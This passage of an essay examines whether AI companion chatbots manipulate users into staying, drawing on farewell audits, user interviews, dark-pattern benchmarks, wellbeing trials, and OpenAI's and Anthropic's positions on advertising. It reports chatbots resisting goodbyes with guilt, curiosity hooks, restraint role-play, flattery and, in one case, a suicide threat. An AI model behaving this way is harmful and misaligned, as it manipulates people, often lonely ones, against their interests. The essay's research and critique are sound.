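In the audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that produced any, at less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. A higher rate would be expected if training for engagement makes chatbots try to keep their users, because Chai trained on labels that rated replies higher when they drew at least two more messages. In the experiment with Jessie, the curiosity tactic led to 3.6 more messages on average and the neutral farewell to almost none, so a system trained on Chai's labels should have learned to favour the tactic.

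The result counts against the simple idea that a company's stated interest in engagement predicts how its chatbot behaves at a goodbye. Three plausible explanations could still save the hypothesis. Chai published its method in 2023 and may have changed it before the audit. The researchers also used Chai's interface for software developers, which may not select replies in the same way as the app. Finally, Chai's full method penalised replies that users rejected, so it could have eliminated clingy replies that annoyed people.

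Comparing the apps' revenue models gives the hypothesis a little more support. Talkie, which earns partly from advertisements and consumable items, tried to keep users from leaving about twice as often as Replika and Character.AI, which relied more heavily on subscriptions at the time of the audit.

Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, differs from the others in that its makers designed it for mental health and wellness. They could still have a financial interest in use, since a wellness app that sells subscriptions also needs people to renew. Flourish accepted 200 goodbyes in a row, which shows that a companion app can let users leave, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its business model.

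The audit's 200 goodbyes per app are enough to measure each app's rate to within about five to seven percentage points, so most of the differences between apps are real. But a comparison of business models has a sample of only six apps. The apps also differ in their language models, instructions, characters and users, and any of these could produce the same ranking. Even if engagement training had no effect, Chai would have had a one-in-five chance of coming last among the five.

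Following one app through a change in how it makes money would be more informative. Character.AI, for example, added advertising around the time of the experiments and in-app purchases later. If a repeat of the audit found more attempts to keep users from leaving after those changes, revenue would become a more likely cause, although the company also changed its models in that period.

### Sixteen relationships

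The audit's conversations lasted a few minutes. In a study published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries about their romances with chatbots. These users had more to lose by leaving. Most also shared excerpts of their chats in response to prompts, such as one about bedtime conversations.

In the most alarming case, a woman's companion on Character.AI insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with him, the chatbot wrote that he would kill himself if she left. Another user had created the character, basing him on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. She hadn't read the book, and he had seemed like a gentleman at first. The threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

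Other attempts to leave met gentler resistance. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her wonder whether to keep it. When she logged in again years later to take part in the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

Some companions also discouraged users from leaving before they had tried to. A man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how she was. She replied that she was worried he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he asked what concerned her. A woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Participants also said their companions kept asking follow-up questions. When a man using Grok said that his companion had cheered him up, which could have ended the chat, the companion asked him to describe how he felt now.

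Several of these cases fit well into Chen and Hiniker's category of relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to look after their relationships. Chen and Hiniker point out that such patterns are older than generative AI. For example, a website dialog may imply that the user is letting someone down by declining an offer. A chatbot can do the same with details from the user's own life, and can continue until the user answers.

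Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to hold on to users. Interviews and chat excerpts can show companions doing this, but not whether anyone designed them to. The study also can't show how common these experiences are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on social platforms, sought out some people who had posted about their relationships, and asked directly about conflicts. Participants also chose which excerpts to share.

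Six of the sixteen users had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok, or in one case both Claude and Gemini), so some of the clinging came from products whose companies don't depend on selling companionship. A chatbot may have started acting like an insecure partner because the user's messages steered the conversation toward romance.

### Tests of general assistants

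Researchers have also run larger tests of whether assistants try to retain users, though these rarely involve saying goodbye. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, including user retention. In a typical retention prompt, the user describes a terrible day, says they have nobody to talk to and asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while. Other language models then judged whether the reply tried to foster a sense of friendship that could lead to more use.

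On average, 77% of replies showed the friendliness being measured. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta published for others to run. Meta earns nothing from a longer chat when someone runs its model on their own computer, so the highest score doesn't fit a direct link between revenue and friendliness. All 14 models tested are long out of date.

The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this score is a poor proxy for whether a model tries to keep its users. The objection is a good one, because the user in the prompt asks for company and a warm reply provides it. Nobody in the test tries to leave, so a chatbot could score badly for being kind and still accept a goodbye without complaint. The essay suggests looking instead for chatbots that ask follow-up questions after fully answering, avoid admitting ignorance in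 case the user tries a competitor, or recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature for free.

Later benchmarks fix some of these problems. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the original to nearly 40 models and more than one language, and adds tests for models that write out their reasoning. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests in which a simulated user, who makes typing errors, pursues a hidden aim over several turns. That format works much better than a single prompt for studying farewells, because a tester can say goodbye, see what the chatbot does, and say goodbye again.

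*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful results for current models. The researchers wrote a code of conduct for chatbots' social behaviour with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, and tested 26 models against nine of its requirements. One prohibits engagement hooks, defined as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others prohibit flattery, invented personal experiences and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships. The 969 test messages are real opening messages to ChatGPT or close rewrites of them.

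xAI's Grok 3 broke the requirements in 67.3% of checks, the worst result of any model. Nineteen months later, Grok 4.7 had the best, at 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6% of checks, while the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. These figures combine all nine requirements, so a model's rate for engagement hooks alone could be quite different. They also overstate how often the problems occur in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had drawn bad replies from older models.

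Grok's improvement is striking given xAI's earlier emphasis on time spent. But the benchmark tested Grok's replies to ordinary messages, not the replies of Ani, its jealous companion character. A company can train a well-behaved model and then instruct it to play a clingy girlfriend, so a good score for an assistant doesn't guarantee that a companion built on the same model would also score well.

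Opening messages are also poorly suited to studying goodbyes, which come at the end of a conversation. Huang and colleagues also tested 229 longer conversations, in which the models broke the requirements more often but ranked in broadly the same order.

### Fiction, manners and jealous characters

Fiction in the training data could lead a language model to produce clingy replies to goodbyes even if nobody designed, rewarded or selected them. Some restraint replies in the audit look like fiction. In one that De Freitas quotes, the chatbot narrates in the third person that the character "reached over and grabbed your wrist". This style is common in online role-play and would be unusual in marketing copy.

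Ordinary manners could explain some of the milder replies. People rarely end a conversation in one turn. They express regret, mention one last thing and promise to talk soon, so a model that imitates them will do the same. Friends can usually tell that this is a ritual. The experiments suggest that people feel bound by it with a chatbot too, so a habit copied from human conversation can prolong use without any commercial purpose.

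Role-play characters are another possible cause. PolyBuzz and Talkie, where the researchers picked popular characters at random, had the highest rates. If many popular characters are written as possessive lovers, their farewells may follow from their descriptions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Replika, where the researchers used new profiles instead, had a slightly higher rate than Character.AI. The explanation also doesn't fully separate the users' influence from the company's, because the company decides which characters to show first. If it promotes those that people talk to longest, it may be selecting for jealous ones, even if it doesn't write them.

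Neither imitation of fiction nor training for engagement predicts that Chai would have the lowest rate of the five. The model in Chai's 2023 paper had received extra training on novels, which should have made dramatic farewells more likely.

These causes can also combine. A chatbot could pick up clinging replies from fiction, and the company could leave them in to protect revenue. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies, and a short instruction to accept goodbyes gracefully would be easy to try. If a company knew about the problem and chose not to fix it because usage might fall, it would be about as responsible as if it had written the replies itself.

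An experiment could separate the effects of character and training. Researchers could give an open model three roles: a calm partner, a jealous partner and no character at all. They could then train a copy of the model on engagement labels like Chai's and say goodbye 200 times to each role in both versions, for a total of 1,200 goodbyes, the same number as in the audit. If the jealous partner tried to keep the user equally often in both versions, the character would be the main cause. If the calm partner did so only after the training, the main cause would be training for engagement.

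## Whether longer use serves the people who chat

A chatbot that persuades someone to stay another ten minutes harms them only if they would have spent that time better elsewhere. If longer use generally helped people, a company that earned from it would want much the same thing as its users, and a chatbot's attempts to stop them leaving would be little more than an irritation. Usage figures can't show whether longer use helps, because people often keep doing things they would rather stop.

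### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They had social media feeds in mind, but the model also fits a chat if each item is a message. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user carries on automatically if a message appeals to the impulsive self, and otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The company sees how long the session lasts but not what the user gets out of it.

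Four numbers determine the outcome:

- v is the average value of a message to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each message, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a message hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) messages on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the impulsive self holds the user for another p/(1 − p) messages on average. These bring no benefit and cost W each. This gives

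Expected messages = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table shows five versions of an imaginary companion, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Version | q | p | Messages per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 92.3% | 0% | 13 | 6.5 |
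| Harder to put down | 90% | 75% | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still | 90% | 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| Hardest | 90% | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions would score equally well in an A/B test of session length, although the second gives the user more than three times the benefit. If the company kept making the companion harder to stop using, the company's figures would improve until the user suddenly quit.

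A hook can also come with something of value, such as a good story. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p rises from 0 to 100%. The user then does best when p is 50%, with sessions of 11 messages and a benefit of 6. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 90%, when they last almost 19 messages and the benefit is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy and judges their happiness by their behaviour. Such a company can mistake longer chats for a sign of happiness, so users can lose from them even if the company has no financial interest in keeping them. A company that earns from the extra time has less reason to look for the mistake.

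In this model, the same companion could also suit one person and harm another because W differs between them. W is high for someone who should be asleep. It may be close to zero for someone who is housebound and expects no visitors, so a few wasted messages would do them little harm. Much of the dispute over companions is about what people would be doing without them.

### Fifteen minutes of relief

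Companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A further group chatted with the companion after being told it was a person. Participants rated their loneliness before and after.

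| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking with the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger. Loneliness also fell after people watched YouTube, but that drop could have been chance. People underestimated how much the companion would help, so some who would benefit may never try one.

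The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a question about what they had been asked in the study. Including those who failed it didn't change the main results. The results for the group that believed the AI was a person are less reliable, because only 37% of those told this believed it, and the researchers dropped the rest from the analysis.

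In another of the team's experiments, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. A further experiment suggested that the relief came mainly from feeling heard, and less from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. These results support the companies' claim that their products comfort people, but short-term relief doesn't establish how habitual use affects people over a longer period.

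### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

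On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

Participants' ChatGPT use ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. Those who used it longer were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less, showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. Of these four outcomes, emotional dependence had the strongest link to longer use.

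These are the most quoted results of the trial, but the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this problem.

The randomised part of the trial is less alarming. People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people assigned text, but they were less lonely and less dependent than text users with the same daily use. This comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by making people talk longer. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for time would show the voice's overall effect, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use it.

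Topics had mixed effects too. At the same level of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, dependence was greater with impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and advice rather than affection, which would mean that people can become dependent without falling in love with a character.

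Most participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend an hour or more a day with a character they have known for a year.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people affects them differently from one that doesn't. They worked with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal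 and impersonal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and either emotional or political topics. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people chatted once and answered questions a month later.

| Outcome over the month | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
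|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No clear difference |
| Separation distress, or sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | No clear difference |
| Social health | No clear difference |

Over the month, people found the chatbot less appealing but grew more attached to it. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for being engaging in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Separation distress rose in every group over the same period, and it rose faster among people with a relationship-seeking version. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a distinction that addiction researchers use for people who crave something they no longer enjoy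 much.

At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had chatted only once.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics. The pattern is an early warning sign, not a diagnosis. The rise in distress came mostly from the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some may just have been sorry that a pleasant routine was ending.

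On average, befriending people for a month neither helped nor harmed their emotional health noticeably. The difference was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had chatted only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have done no damage themselves, but taken up time that people could have spent on more helpful conversations.

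Judging by this trial, a company that asked users for ratings after one session would greatly overestimate how much they liked the friendlier version. Even a month-long test would favour it, because users still rated it slightly higher at the end and wanted more of it. Neither test would show that users' wellbeing hadn't changed. The most attractive version was only moderately friendly, and Kirk and colleagues found that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level.

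Participants didn't choose how long to chat, so the trial tested the effect of a kind of chatbot rather than the effect of extra hours. They also came from the general population, so few were heavy users of AI companions.

### Character.AI users

Observational studies cover people who already use companions by choice, a group missing from these trials. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

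Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot. More intensive users reported higher wellbeing, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. That gap was wider among intensive users and those who disclosed more about themselves.

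Companionship users reported about the same wellbeing however intensively they chatted, while among people with other main reasons for using the app, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. The coefficient linking intensity to wellbeing was 0.30 for these other users and 0.31 lower, or practically zero, for companionship users. The gap between the groups therefore widens with intensity, even though companionship users don't report lower wellbeing the more they chat. The intensity score also includes feelings about chatbots, such as emotional connection, so it isn't a pure measure of time.

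People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. If chatbots made up for missing friends, using them for companionship should be linked to a smaller loss of wellbeing among isolated people, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this.

Public accounts of the study have made stronger claims. Diyi Yang, who led the research, told Stanford University (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) also suggests that use affects loneliness. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier, and the paper itself warns that low wellbeing could lead people to seek companionship from chatbots.

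About a year after surveying 1,182 Character.AI users, much of the same team reached 439 of them again for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

How intensively people used chatbots at the first survey didn't directly predict their wellbeing a year later. But intensive users tended to stay intensive users, and those who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing.

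The effect is small if it is real. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing, far too little to notice in any one person. The loss could still matter across millions of users, or be much larger for a few of them.

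The team asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing and current chatbot use. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same figures. Almost two thirds of the original participants also didn't return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The analysis corrects for some differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but it can't account for any that nobody measured.

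### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that questioned people repeatedly. The results suggested that lonely people turned to chatbots for companionship and that this use may have made them lonelier later. But in a further analysis, increased chatbot use didn't lead to lower social connection, and the researchers called their analyses exploratory.

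A study led by Aalto University in Finland reports similarly mixed effects over two years. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, seeking emotional support from a companion can comfort people at first but later draw them away from important relationships. The researchers stress that the effects depend heavily on context.

The randomised trials avoid selection bias but have mostly tested short daily conversations. The observational studies cover long-term companion users but can't separate the effect of use from the reasons for it. A trial could fill the gap by recruiting people who already chat for an hour or more a day and asking a random half of them to cut their chat time by 50% for three months. If their wellbeing and time with friends improved, the extra use had been harming them. If they became lonelier, it had been helping, although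 loneliness in the first week or two might reflect only the discomfort of breaking a habit.

### Signs of addiction

Some users describe their own use as out of control. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including escalating use, distress when away from the chatbot, harm to other parts of life and failed attempts to quit.

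The coach was the role most often linked to disruption of daily life, at 25%, followed by the guardian, at 19%. Both ranked above the romantic partner, even though users also credited them with practical benefits such as personal growth. With romantic partners, the most common sign was using the chatbot to change one's mood, at 38%. The result for coaches fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that heavy users can become dependent through impersonal conversations.

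One poster felt anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend, but also felt bad while chatting because he wasn't real. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues measured.

The percentages don't measure how common addiction is. People who are content with a companion have less reason to write about it, and for the Character.AI community the researchers kept only popular posts, which are probably more dramatic than the rest. The signs of addiction also overlap with benefits. Someone who talks to a companion to calm down after work is using it to change their mood, much as they might use a bath. Failed attempts to quit and damage to the rest of life are more worrying signs, because they suggest that the reflective self has lost control.

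### What users say they gain

Some users say companions comfort them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of the Replika app store reviews they collected mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, and the others averaged 4.0. One reviewer, whose girlfriend had just left, had nobody else to talk to about it and found the conversations calming. A reviewer of Cleverbot, a much older chatbot, wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". People who disliked an app may have left without reviewing it, so the ratings don't show that it helps the average lonely person.

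Companions are also available when other people are not. Without a chatbot, someone upset at three in the morning may have nobody to talk to. In the 15-minute experiment, people who did nothing became lonelier. It is unfair to compare companions with good friends when users have no friend to call, unless the companion is the reason they stopped looking for one.

The third benefit is practice. A shy person can rehearse an invitation or an apology without risking embarrassment, and a chatbot can encourage them to try it with a real person. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, about 15% of ChatGPT's text messages suggested social activities and 19% suggested ways to develop social skills. The trial didn't test whether participants' social skills improved. Practicing with a companion that never gets bored or offended may also be poor preparation for talking to people.

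An adult may also reasonably prefer an evening of role-play to an evening out, even if it doesn't raise their score on a wellbeing scale. Most people don't choose novels or football matches for their health. This objection is weaker for people who say they want to stop and can't.

### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

The clearest gains are for people who feel lonely now and have no better company available. People who use Character.AI mainly for fun or out of curiosity also seem to do well, though happier people may be more likely to use it that way.

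The evidence on isolated people is mixed. In the 2025 survey, friends and family made less difference to wellbeing among intensive chatbot users, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that chatbots weaken the benefits of human contact. But the same result may also mean that isolated people gained more from intensive use than sociable people did, provided they weren't using chatbots mainly for companionship. The coefficient linking intensive use to higher wellbeing was about 0.36 for people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and about 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger.

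Longer use is most likely to harm people who chat instead of sleeping, seeing friends or getting professional help. In exploratory results from the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion apps before the trial became more dependent on ChatGPT, as did those who trusted it more. People who tended to form strong attachments, or to avoid their own emotions, ended up lonelier. These associations don't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, but a company could use them to decide which users to check on.

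The chatbot's behaviour may matter as much as the user's traits. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks of conversations between 110 people and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and when the distress came from within, it increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help. Longer use therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot try harder to keep its user, although asking fewer questions could also give it less information about what is wrong.

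As with playing time in games, an average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people, and a company that selects for retention may end up with more such people among its users. In the two-wave study, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using them a year later. Those who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone else. Selecting for retention therefore favours heavy users, whether they chat for fun or have stopped seeing their friends.

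## What restrains companies from seeking more of users' time

A company that would earn more from longer chats doesn't have to pursue them. Computing costs discourage companies from seeking some chats, though this restraint weakens as those costs fall. Users may also quit if they notice manipulation. A company can promise not to seek more of users' time, and governments can forbid certain ways of seeking it. So far the promises go further than most of the laws, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether companies keep them.

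### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. It wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its example shows the question "is this a good time for a break?" with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping.

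In January 2026, before it started showing ads, OpenAI made a firmer promise in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company also promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, never let them influence answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers.

If OpenAI keeps its promise about time, it can't train ChatGPT the way Chai trained its reward model in 2023, by favouring replies that keep the user chatting. But the promise doesn't cover return visits. In its August statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and return visits had counted in favour of HH, the version of GPT-4o that users found too flattering. Two months after the statement, the head of ChatGPT sent employees the memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users.

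If a new version of ChatGPT turned one twenty-minute visit a day into five two-minute visits, time spent would fall by half, and OpenAI could release it without breaking its promise. The drop would look reassuring whether the user was getting quicker answers or had started checking with ChatGPT before every small decision.

### Advertising in ChatGPT since then

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads had reached 89 countries by October.

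That is about $1 a year per weekly user, or 8 cents a month. The cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States. If one weekly user in a hundred subscribed at that price for a year, the subscriptions would bring in almost as much as all the advertising.

The incentive could become much stronger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. Even with two billion weekly users, the company would need to earn $50 a year in ad revenue per user, fifty times what it earns now. It could get there without more use, by charging more for each ad or showing more ads per conversation, or it could get people to use ChatGPT more.

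In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. OpenAI earns nothing from such a campaign during an hour of chat about loneliness unless the user clicks on something, and its original rules kept ads away from conversations about mental health. The ads therefore give OpenAI more reason to encourage conversations about things to buy than companionship. They also give it a reason to encourage frequent use, because someone who asks ChatGPT about everything will eventually ask about something that's for sale.

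OpenAI presented advertising partly as a way to give people more free use. Once free users' conversations can carry ads, the company has less reason to limit their use. The extra time helps a student who is stuck on one more problem, but it may be bad for someone who stays up too late chatting.

ChatGPT's ads are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published in October, introduces a visual format shown on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the format as advertising during the processing time between prompts. The more prompts a user sends, then, the more waits there are during which ChatGPT can show an ad.

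OpenAI has also changed its rules on what advertisers may promote, and now allows some health and finance ads. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the rules between March and August. These changes do not necessarily conflict with the January promise, which concerned the conversations that ads appear beside rather than the products advertised, but they do show that OpenAI revises its advertising policy often.

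### The critics' doubts

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the ad tests began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she writes that she doesn't consider ads immoral and that the first ones will probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worries about later versions, because the company is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which once promised users a vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes.

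Hitzig also suggests that OpenAI may already be eroding its principles. She cites reports that the company optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. The New York Times investigation of HH supports the claim about daily active users, but it contains no evidence that anyone asked for flattery.

A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that OpenAI will probably keep its promises to keep ads separate and data private in the short term, but that its promise about time spent "looks harder to maintain". Banner ads and limited data have worked well enough for other companies, so the first two promises may cost OpenAI little. Giving up extra use could cost it more as advertising grows.

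In its August announcement, OpenAI repeats the promises about labels, independent answers and privacy, but not the one about time spent. It says the principles as a whole guide the company, so the omission is weak evidence of a change. It also says that measures of trust "have remained strong", but gives no figures. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals of ads. Neither measure could detect that a chatbot had become slightly better at keeping users, because users who enjoy its company would probably trust it more.

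Hitzig proposes replacing voluntary principles with a board that has binding authority and includes independent experts and representatives of users. It would decide what conversational data companies can use for targeted ads, which policy changes are material and what companies must tell users about them. This would make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. But her proposal focuses on data, and a board without authority over training and product tests couldn't stop a company from choosing versions of a chatbot because they bring users back.

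She also proposes a different source of revenue. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural service. An AI company would then depend less on its free users' attention, though it would still want to turn them into subscribers.

### Anthropic's case against ads

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

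Anthropic also objects to ads that are clearly separate from the answers, because such ads would reward the company for how much time people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. This objection is stronger than the worry about biased recommendations, because labeling ads and choosing them in a separate system don't remove that incentive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI selects ads outside the system that writes replies. This keeps advertisers from influencing individual answers, but OpenAI could still train its next model to bring people back more often.

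Part of Anthropic's argument also applies to the subscriptions it sells, since people who stop using Claude will probably cancel. But subscriptions give Anthropic less incentive to seek more of users' time than ads would. It also earns money from contracts with businesses, and a business that pays for finished work has little use for a chatbot that prolongs conversations.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make the promise. It advertised Claude's lack of ads during the Super Bowl, according to Axios, and would lose credibility if it reversed course. That gives the promise some force, though Anthropic has left itself room to change its mind and says it would explain why if it did. Hitzig points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a different revenue strategy, so its example doesn't show that a free service for a billion people could do without ads.

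### What an outsider can check

Users can see whether ads on a free ChatGPT account are labeled and whether Claude has ads, but it is much harder to check whether advertising influences answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* relays the criticism that users can't tell whether a company has subtly adjusted its replies, because they have no access to its training. Even comparing accounts with and without ads would miss an adjustment that affected both.

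The promise about time spent is even harder to check, because it concerns the company's reasons. ChatGPT sessions could get longer because the model had become able to handle harder tasks, or shorter because the most devoted users had left for rivals. An outsider who saw only the change could not tell whether OpenAI had sought it.

Researchers could test the promise by saying goodbye to each new version of the chatbot a few hundred times, as De Freitas and his team did with companion apps, and recording how often it tries to continue the conversation. A rising rate would be a reason to doubt the promise, but a steady one would be less informative because a company could encourage return visits in ways that don't show at a goodbye.

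Internal records would be far better evidence. An auditor would need to see which signals were used to train the model, which measures the company used to decide each launch, and what targets the product team had. The most convincing evidence of restraint would be a company releasing a new version that served users better even though it reduced both session length and return visits.

### The clause California dropped

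An early version of California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have regulated engagement directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes this version, which would also have required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results.

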